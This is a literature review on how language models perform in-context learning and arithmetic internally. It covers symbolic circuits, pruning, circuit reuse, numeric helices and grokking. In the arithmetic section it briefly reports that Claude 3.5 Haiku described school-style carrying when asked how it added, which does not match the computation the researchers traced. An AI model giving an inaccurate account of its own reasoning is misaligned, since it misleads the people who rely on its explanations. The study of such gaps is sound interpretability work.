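    cloud ^ spoon ^ cloud
    grape ^ door ^

The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "grape". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "door". The words are arbitrary, so their meanings won't help the model, and it can't copy the answer from an earlier line.

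Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 95% of such problems right after two examples. They traced this to a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn words into variables. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first one and pass on its position in the line instead of the word itself. The model now has a signal for "this is an A".
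2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern over the variables. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each finished line, find that it was an A both times, and predict another A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* turn the variable back into a word. They look for the A in the unfinished line and retrieve "grape".

To check that the first two stages carry variables, Yang and colleagues compared "lamp, fork, lamp" with "fork, lamp, lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the final "lamp" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Patching the heads' activity from one kind of prompt into the other moved the answer towards the other pattern. Information about the final word alone could not have caused this. To test the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern fixed and swapped the words in the last line.

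They also removed heads in order of their effect. For each stage, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero, whereas removing the least relevant heads in the same layers had a similar effect only once almost all the heads were gone. However, the patching and ablation experiments used only 20 prompts each.

The symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors, since the scores for these two roles had a correlation of 0.82. They were not ordinary induction heads, because symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores.

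On ABA problems, these heads carried much the same signal whatever the words were, but the main experiments kept the format fixed. Opiełka and colleagues changed the format and found that function vectors depend heavily on it. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the heads generalise well across words but poorly across formats.

The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads don't generalise perfectly across words either. Their outputs still contained some information about which words were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues describe the circuit as an approximate version of symbol processing, and suggest that this leftover information might explain why models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

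### From ten examples to one or none

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied what the examples contribute to this circuit in three smaller models. The clearest case was Gemma 2-2B, which solved 17% of ABA problems after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. From the first example onwards, mostly the same heads had the largest effects at each stage, and their individual effects grew by up to eight times as examples were added. In Qwen 3-4B, the ranking of the top heads changed more.

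Wessel then ran prompts with ten examples, saved the activity of the circuit's heads, and patched it into prompts with one example or none. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. The table gives the main results for the ABA pattern, with 200 prompts in each condition.

| Examples in the prompt | Heads patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
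|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| One | All three stages | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| One | Induction, same words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| One | Induction, different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| None | None | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| None | Induction and retrieval | 56.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| None | Retrieval only | 17.5% | 48.0% | 15.5% |
| None | Induction, same words | 31.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
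| None | Induction, different words | 23.0% | 38.5% | 1.0% |

The headline figures need careful interpretation because patching the retrieval heads could simply have inserted the answer. In the 56% result, the prompt with ten examples ended in the same unfinished line as the prompt without examples, so both had the same answer, which retrieval heads carry. Patching these heads alone gave only 17.5% accuracy in Gemma, which Wessel takes as evidence against this explanation. But it gave 48% in Llama, two-thirds of the accuracy from patching both stages.

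Patches from prompts with entirely different words avoid this problem, because they can't contain the answer. Wessel tried these only on the symbolic induction heads. With one example in the prompt, they worked as well as patches with matching words in Llama, and kept 69% of the gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. With no examples, they raised accuracy to 38.5% in Llama and 23% in Gemma. In Qwen, they barely raised accuracy on ABA, but raised it from 2.5% to 26.5% on ABB.

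Llama's heads therefore seem to carry a signal for the pattern that barely depends on the words. Gemma and Qwen appear to combine such a signal with information about particular words, consistent with the traces of word identity that Yang and colleagues found.

Function vectors had a larger effect. Wessel averaged the activity of 29 heads in Gemma over many ten-example prompts and added the resulting vector to prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. Disabling the retrieval heads cut these scores to 13% and 29%, while disabling the symbolic induction heads left them at 65% and 89%. The vector could therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to turn the variable into a word. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its natural strength, it raised ABA accuracy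 only to 2%.

Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so in one sense the circuit must exist before the prompt. Wessel's more substantial finding is that the later stages can work on a line with no examples before it, provided they receive a signal for the pattern. She interprets this to mean that the examples strengthen an input to an existing mechanism rather than assemble a new procedure. This is close to task recognition, except that the model recognises a pattern that applies to any words.

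A model could contain one sub-network for ABA and another for ABB, each of which works for any words. The patching results make this less likely, because activity from the same heads produced an A or a B depending on the prompt it came from. That looks more like one mechanism with a variable setting. However, the patterns are extremely simple, and a model could have this mechanism and still use narrow ones for translation or arithmetic.

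Wessel also examined Gemma on letter-string analogies, such as changing "a b c" to "a b d". The top induction and retrieval heads were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the top heads in the abstraction stage were different. For this task, she did not repeat the patching between prompts with different numbers of examples. Her results come from a short workshop paper by a single independent researcher, so they should carry less weight until others reproduce them.

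### What kind of training produces variables

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to find out when variables appear. They tested for variables by measuring the average difference in network activity between ABA and ABB examples, adding it to the activity on new prompts, and counting how often the answer switched to the other pattern. They took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

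More varied training made the switch much more reliable. It almost never worked in networks trained on 200 different prompts, which they had memorised, but always worked in those trained on 100,000. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 words could solve new problems, yet the switch worked only 5% of the time. With at least 500 words, it worked almost every time. When Li and Webb kept the vocabulary at 100 words but trained on ten patterns instead of two, it worked 95% of the time. The ten patterns were also five words long instead of three, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

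They also made some words appear only as A or only as B in training. When this applied to every word, networks still did well on ordinary test problems, but the switch almost never worked. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks failed when the test reversed the words' roles, presumably because they had learned which words went with which role, but they passed with larger vocabularies.

This evidence from inside the networks supports the argument that varied training favours abstraction, but it doesn't explain the whole circuit in large language models. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but neither of the two later stages. They applied the pattern by gradually rearranging the activity at the last position until the right word was ready for output. Even a plain network without attention heads passed the switching test every time. Li and Webb suggest that the missing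 stages might need a wider variety of patterns and more uncertainty about which one applies, but they have not tested this.

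## Do shared components or many parallel ones produce the answer?

Removing narrow components from a model should damage only a few tasks, while removing general ones should damage many. If few-shot performance depends mainly on a small set of general components, researchers should also be able to remove much of the rest with little loss in performance.

### Removing heads and layers

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads from OPT-66B, an open model similar to GPT-3, with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They used 14 tasks, mostly questions that required common sense, factual knowledge or reading a passage. For each task they ranked the heads by importance, removed the least important 10%, measured accuracy, and repeated. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

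The model could lose a much smaller share of its *feed-forward layers*, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, than of its attention heads. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of OPT-66B's parameters. With examples in the prompt, accuracy began to fall steeply once 10% of these layers were removed. Even so, removing 20% of them together with 60% of the heads lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points on prompts with five examples.

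Attention heads that mattered for one task tended to matter for others. On prompts without examples, the top 30% of heads for one reading task overlapped by 71% and 76% with the top 30% for two common-sense tasks, compared with the 30% expected by chance. A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks also worked almost as well as a task's own ranking on a set of maths questions left out of the average. It worked less well on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

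For attention heads, these results favour the abstraction account, because narrow sub-networks that used different heads would not overlap so much. But heads mainly move information around, so the narrow sub-networks could instead be in the feed-forward layers, which the model could not do without. The 14 tasks were also all questions in English, so some of the shared heads may be needed for any English question.

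### Pruning facts before few-shot learning

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed individual weights, instead of whole components, from OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured how many weights they could prune before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 30% |
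| Recalling facts (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Finding an answer in a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Giving a false answer stated in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning the rule of a small neural network from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

In the last three tasks, each example was a list of four whole numbers with a label set by a random function, so the models had to rely on the examples.

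Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern. OPT's 13-billion-parameter model did more than 5% worse on factual recall than its 30-billion-parameter model, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model was still good enough to find answers in a passage.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that facts need storage in proportion to their number, whereas a small set of weights could act as a general learning procedure for many tasks. The results fit this kind of abstraction well, but they are less informative about ordinary few-shot prompts because Jin and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that need a lot of background knowledge, such as translation. Narrow sub-networks would be most useful for those tasks. A model could have a compact general procedure for classifying lists of numbers and still rely on many narrow sub-networks for language.

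A high tolerance for pruning also doesn't prove that the procedure is compact, because a collection of redundant estimators would tolerate it too.

### How other layers compensate

Redundant layers can compensate when another layer is disrupted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

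A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than it had before, as if it were taking over. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this case in their warning about backup heads.

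Only the first of these changes looks like a backup. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 points to an answer's score, and a later feed-forward layer subtracts half of whatever has been added, leaving 2 points. Deleting the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 points instead of 4, even though no other component has supplied the answer. In the 23rd of the model's 32 layers, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from feed-forward layers in this way.

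An earlier study suggested that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout.

The extra contribution from a second attention layer is evidence against a single chain in which every stage is necessary. But it doesn't favour narrow sub-networks over general ones, because the second layer might contain a copy of a general component. The experiment also tested factual recall, not few-shot learning.

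### Components that several tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model has to continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a ring to" with "Anna". In the second, it reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour.

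Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Tom" or "pencil") and end with heads that copy a word into the answer. They differ in the middle, where *inhibition heads* in the name task steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while a different group of heads in the colour task steers them towards the right object. Of the 32 heads in the colour circuit, 25 (78%) were also in the name circuit.

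GPT-2 Medium was only 49.6% accurate on the colour task, where guessing among the three colours would score 33%. The inhibition heads were active but sent an unclear signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the name circuit. The same heads can therefore serve two tasks with different wording, which favours the abstraction account. But Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit other researchers found for judging which number is greater has almost nothing in common with the name circuit.

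Two circuits can also overlap because they both contain components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this by including unrelated tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, once with whole components (heads and feed-forward layers) and once with single neurons. The table gives the results of their main method.

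| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the circuits of different tasks (1 = identical) | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Removing the components for one task hurt an unrelated task about as much as it hurt that one, so at that level the circuits are hardly specific to their tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect general-purpose components, though their experiment with the four heads is harder to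 explain that way.

The neuron results suggest the opposite. The neurons were specific to a task and differed from one example to the next, as expected if the model used many narrow components. But the method, like activation patching, misses neurons that behave the same way in the two prompts it compares. An abstract variable could also be spread over many neurons, with different ones standing out in different examples.

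Addition was an exception among the six tasks because it seems to rely partly on components of its own. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Other recent measurements fall between these extremes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3-12B, the circuits for any two text-rating tasks shared about half or more of their components, and that larger models used several equivalent pathways. This looks like a general procedure with redundant copies. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the connections in circuits for variants of a single task had an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66. If those variants require the same skill, a model with one fully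 shared procedure should have shown more overlap.

None of these percentages reliably measures how abstract a model is. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same task by two methods, and the two circuits overlapped by 0.23, less than the main method's circuits for different tasks overlapped with each other. To find out what the parts do, researchers have to examine a single skill closely, and they have done this most thoroughly for addition.

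### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 sums in plain English, with worked examples in the prompt. These were its scores:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit test problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 answered all 17 of those additions from memory, its correct answers to the other additions made up more than 79% of the addition test. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as spreadsheet columns, but even if it missed nine out of ten appearances, memory could account for less than a tenth of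 the test.

Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong arithmetic answers and found that it often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was calculating the answers instead of looking them up in a table.

Longer sums sometimes gave a different impression. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with 99999999, then gave the same answer to 12345678 + 8765432, when the correct answer was 21111110. The paper's guess is that GPT-3 remembered the first sum from the internet. This is only one case, but it shows how a model might calculate some sums and retrieve others.

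These tests rule out memorization of complete sums as the main explanation for GPT-3's scores on three-digit arithmetic. They don't show that the model used a general procedure, because a network can also solve new problems by combining many partial rules.

### Heuristics in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules inside Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J models. They located the circuit for simple arithmetic and examined the neurons in it that most affected the answer. Many neurons responded to a recognisable numerical pattern and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. For example, one neuron in a late layer strongly raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005". The researchers labelled this neuron with two heuristics, one for answers with that pattern of digits and one for answers between 4 and 6.

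For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond because the first number is between 30 and 40, another because the answer should be between 90 and 100, and another because it should end in 5. Each adds a little to the scores of many answers, so none can solve the sum alone, but 95 gets the highest total because it fits the most patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by disabling neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Of the three analyses described here, theirs is the closest to the ensemble account.

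### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the vectors that represent numbers. Two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also among those that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The third was Llama 3.1-8B. They found that the vector for a number *a* was close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

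The first term increases steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle, where positions repeat every T steps, so numbers with the same last digit share a position on the T = 10 circle. Combining the steady increase of the first term with a circle gives a helix.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. This is how it works for 36 + 59:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Answer it indicates |
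|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The smaller circle can be useful even though the larger one seems to make it unnecessary. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the larger circle, so a slight error would turn 95 into 94 or 96, but they are 36° apart on the smaller one. The larger circle is therefore suited to the approximate size of the answer and the smaller one to its last digit.

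To check that the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and constructed activity for the other 20% from the fit. Patching this activity into the model restored the right answers better than patching in a standard statistical summary of the vectors. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as disabling the whole layer.

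A rotation that works for any pair of numbers on the circle is a general procedure, so this analysis favours the abstraction account. But the evidence is stronger for the helix than for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the models build a helix for the answer from the helices for the two numbers, but they did not isolate the calculation that does this. They also found that other tasks with numbers needed structure beyond the helix.

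### Two parallel paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a substitute network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They found that the model adds numbers using two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit.

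Here is how the paths combine for 36 + 59, with invented figures for the scores:

1. The size path registers that one number is in the high thirties and the other is close to 60. It puts the answer somewhere from 88 to 97 and adds 3 points to each number in that range.
2. The last-digit path registers a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A feature for that pair acts like an entry in a lookup table and adds 3 points to every number ending in 5.
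3. The number 95 gets 6 points, and every other number gets 3 at most.

Ten consecutive numbers always include exactly one that ends in 5, so the path that estimates the sum's size only has to be right to within about 5. No step carries a 1, because 36 and 59 add up to more than 90 and the estimate already includes the carry. Yet Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying, so its explanation is poor evidence of what it computes.

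This also weakens Brown and colleagues' reading of GPT-3's mistakes. If the size path put the total between 80 and 89, the model would answer 85, just as someone who forgot to carry would.

### Three descriptions of one calculation

The three analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues described individual neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark described the pattern that many neurons form together, and Lindsey and colleagues described groups of features. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 responds to one position on the circle with T = 10, and a neuron that responds to answers from 90 to 100 responds to a stretch of the larger circle or of the line. Lindsey and colleagues' two paths split the calculation in much the same way as the two circles.

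Claude 3.5 Haiku might still work differently from the open models, since no team applied all three methods to the same model. But differences between models can't explain the disagreement between the first two teams, because both studied two of the same models.

The two accounts differ on what organises the calculation. One possibility is that the model performs a rotation, and the heuristics are how that rotation appears in individual neurons. The other is that the model learned the heuristics separately, and the helix is just a convenient description of their combined effect. Disabling the neurons for a given pattern doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because in either case the damage should be greatest for sums that match the pattern.

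*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports another kind of parallel structure, with separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds in four open models, each at least 98.5% accurate on the paper's addition problems. Three of the models read a number such as 147 as a single token, so their input doesn't separate the digits. Separate pathways resemble the school method of addition more closely than a single estimate of size does, though the tens pathway must still get information about carries from somewhere.

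### Narrow parts that cover every case

This kind of addition is hard to classify as narrow or general. The feature for 6 and 9 stores a result instead of deriving it, and it is useful in only 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But 100 such entries give the last digit of any sum, however long the numbers are, and children who learn to add memorise the same 100 results. The school method is general because it applies those results to every column in turn, so using a lookup table doesn't by itself make a method narrow.

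The size path has a more limited range. A set of features that each respond to numbers near a particular value, such as 36 or 60, can cover every two-digit sum, including those absent from training. Within that range, the path could be as reliable as a general procedure, but it would fail for numbers beyond it unless the model had learned features for those too.

Addition looks more abstract when the context varies than when the numbers do. Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition features active in very different texts, including journal references, where the model could predict the year of publication from the volume number. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested five open models on short calculations written in numerals or words, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". The circuits for the two versions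 overlapped more than those for most other pairs of tasks, and each circuit could largely perform the other version of the task. The models used a noticeably different circuit to spell out the same expression without calculating it.

The models were still less accurate with words than with numerals. Llama 3.1-8B scored 96.0% with numerals and 85.2% with words, and Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% and 60.0%. The extra errors could arise before the shared part of the circuit, when the models convert words into numbers. Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuit for deciding which part of an expression to calculate first was of little use for calculating the answer. They suspect that the models don't work through an expression step by step and may rely on memory or heuristics instead.

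So the components of addition can be narrow in the numbers they handle and general in the contexts where they work. The simple version of either account doesn't fit this well. A sub-network tied to one format would not be active in both sums and journal references, and a fully general rule would not need separate features for numbers near 36. The components also don't fit the idea of an averaging ensemble very well, because one path computes the last digit, the other computes the size of the sum, and the answer depends on both.

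Few-shot examples add little to this. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), Gemma 2-2B was given two worked sums before each new one, and further examples made only a marginal difference. This looks like task recognition, meaning that the examples help the model identify a task it can already do.

### What errors on longer numbers can reveal

If a model added numbers column by column, as taught in school, with the same small chance of error in every column, its accuracy would fall slowly as the numbers got longer. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit sums, which corresponds to 92.9% accuracy per column. At that rate it would have scored 74% on four-digit sums and 69% on five-digit sums, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%. GPT-3 therefore didn't have a column procedure that worked equally well at every length. It may have had no such procedure at all, or the cause could be the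 way it split longer numbers into tokens, which Gwern blamed for some of its mistakes.

The position of the errors would be more informative than their number. For example, 36,482 + 59,175 is 95,657. A model with only the two paths might estimate the total to within 500 and compute that the last digit is 7. That leaves a hundred candidates, so it should usually get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong. A faulty column procedure could fail at any digit, though it would fail most often where there is a carry.

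In short sums, errors of exactly 10 can also help distinguish a dropped carry from a poor estimate of the sum's size. For 36 + 59, a dropped carry gives 85, while a poor estimate could give 85 or 105. Poor estimates would also cause about as many errors in sums without a carry as in sums with one.

Longer numbers also change the layout of a problem, which can cause errors unrelated to addition. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests for layout and arithmetic errors separately. It trains small transformers on two-digit sums in a fixed layout, such as 49+07=056. One test puts the same small numbers in a longer layout, such as 049+007=0056, and a model that fails it has a problem with the layout. Other tests use real three-digit sums, first without a carry into the hundreds and then with one. A model that passes the layout test but fails only on sums with a new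 carry has a problem with the arithmetic.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested carrying directly in three versions of a model that writes out its calculation. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but carries alone didn't explain the errors. The models scored 96.8% to 100% on sums where a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8%, their lowest scores, on sums whose digits suggested a long chain of carries that didn't occur. A reliable column-by-column procedure would get these right, because it checks each column before carrying. The models seem to have responded partly to how the digits looked, even though they were writing out the steps.

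## Do narrow solutions come first in training and then give way?

Part of Gwern's argument is that memorising sub-networks come first and more general ones later overtake them. Researchers can test this by saving copies of a network during training, called *checkpoints*, and comparing how they work.

"Overtake" could describe different changes. A general sub-network might replace a narrow one that shares no parts with it, build on the narrow one and keep using its output, or remain alongside it and handle different inputs. Removing the narrow sub-network from the fully trained network helps to tell these apart. The network should lose very little if the narrow sub-network has been replaced, and should lose its general ability if the general sub-network builds on the narrow one. If both remain and handle different inputs, it should lose only the cases that the narrow one handles.

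### Grokking and replacement

The clearest evidence that general solutions replace narrow ones comes from grokking. A small network trained on an artificial task first gets all its training examples right but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with no added training data, its accuracy on new examples jumps to 100%.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this in a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network trained on 1,000 of the about a trillion possible inputs and had to learn which three numbers determined the answer.

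At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that gave the same predictions as the whole network. This set shrank by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise, ending up with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons could recognise one combination each. Merrill and colleagues showed that six neurons can also be enough, and they suspect that the networks learned something like this. If so, the general solution was a lookup table that ignored the 37 irrelevant numbers.

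The final six or eight neurons did almost nothing during the memorising phase. Shortly before the jump in accuracy, their weights began to grow rapidly, while those of the other neurons shrank. Afterwards, the other neurons could no longer reproduce the network's predictions by themselves.

Even so, the early sub-network may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained small transformers on tables of addition and division. Before grokking, the division network got almost no unseen cases right, but the addition network did much better than chance. Its accuracy matched the share of unseen sums that reversed a sum from training, such as 8 + 3 when the network had seen 3 + 8. The addition network had apparently learned the general rule that order doesn't matter and applied it to memorised answers.

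### Why weight decay can favour general circuits

Gwern's argument needs something to penalise a memorising sub-network for its size, which the ordinary training loss does not do. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay supplies the penalty. It adds a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

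A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which normally requires larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it can give correct answers high scores with small weights. When two circuits fit the training data, training should strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

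A memorising circuit, like a table of sums, has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit, like an addition procedure, stays equally efficient, and it becomes the more efficient of the two above a critical number of examples. Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn, because otherwise there would be no memorising phase.

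The theory predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise with further training, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. They trained one-layer transformers on wrap-around addition (modulo 113) until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on only some of the same examples. When this smaller set was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay barely affected the critical size, as the theory also predicts.

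They also looked for networks in which the two circuits were evenly matched. Of 200 networks trained on slightly more data than the estimated critical size, at least six clearly generalised only partially. One reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

These results support Gwern's argument, but only when there is enough data. With too little data, the same pressure turns a general solution back into a memorising one. The theory is also incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

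They don't expect language models to switch so sharply. Grokking requires one group of circuits that is inefficient but learned quickly and another that is efficient but learned slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Networks that grok also train many times on the same small set of examples, whereas large language models train on most of their text only once.

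### BERT's shared heads

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested whether narrow solutions are replaced in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by predicting yes whenever the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on trick examples, such as "The doctor advised the president" paired with "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, and its accuracy on trick examples began to rise much later, which resembles grokking.

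Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against a general sub-network replacing a narrow one during training. They pruned the finished model 12 times with different random settings, first removing half of its components and then 70%. The sub-networks did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one type of trick example ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% at the first level of pruning. Every sub-network, including those that failed almost all the trick examples, kept the same nine attention heads, which were already present just before the model began to generalise. As the model generalised, the smallest sub-network that could match it on trick examples became much larger. If a general sub-network had replaced a narrow one, the two should have had few components in common, and the sub-network needed to match the full model should have shrunk.

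Bhaskar and colleagues then removed some of the nine heads from the full model. In this table, "clause after *if*" means examples such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran.

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | Clause after *if* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One shared head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
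| Three shared heads in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| One shared head in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Without the three heads in layers 2 to 4, the model almost always accepted the swapped sentences. Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that these heads compute simple features and that the model generalises by adding heads that use those features. The early components therefore remain necessary.

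The nine heads don't all play the same role, though. Removing the one in layer 10 improved accuracy on *if* clauses, so that head may compete with the more general solution. The model still accepted swapped sentences after losing three supposedly heuristic heads, so other components must also be able to produce the shortcut.

The difference between the tasks may explain why BERT reused components and Merrill and colleagues' networks didn't. When the answer is the product of three numbers, knowing two of them gives no information about it, so a partial solution is little help in finding the full one. Matching the words in two sentences is a useful first step in comparing who did what to whom. BERT may also have had word-matching heads before fine-tuning, since five of the nine were in every sub-network for a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning. Bhaskar and colleagues found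 similar results in RoBERTa and, with some differences, in GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

### In-context learning that fades

A general method can also come first and then give way to a narrower one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

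To measure in-context learning, Singh and colleagues randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 in each test prompt, so memorised labels were useless. The networks learned to use the examples but later lost much of this ability, even though their training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, they slowly got better at recalling labels from their weights. Most of the experiments ran for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before in-context learning peaked.

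Networks trained on a limited number of Markov chains also lost a general method after developing it. Singh and colleagues found several conditions that affect how long in-context learning lasts:

| Condition | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters in training | Reaches a higher peak and fades more slowly |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Peaks much later and fades slowly |
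| Some characters far more common than others | Never appears |
| A wider network | Reaches a higher peak and fades more slowly |
| A deeper network | No consistent change |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | Does not fade during the training tested |

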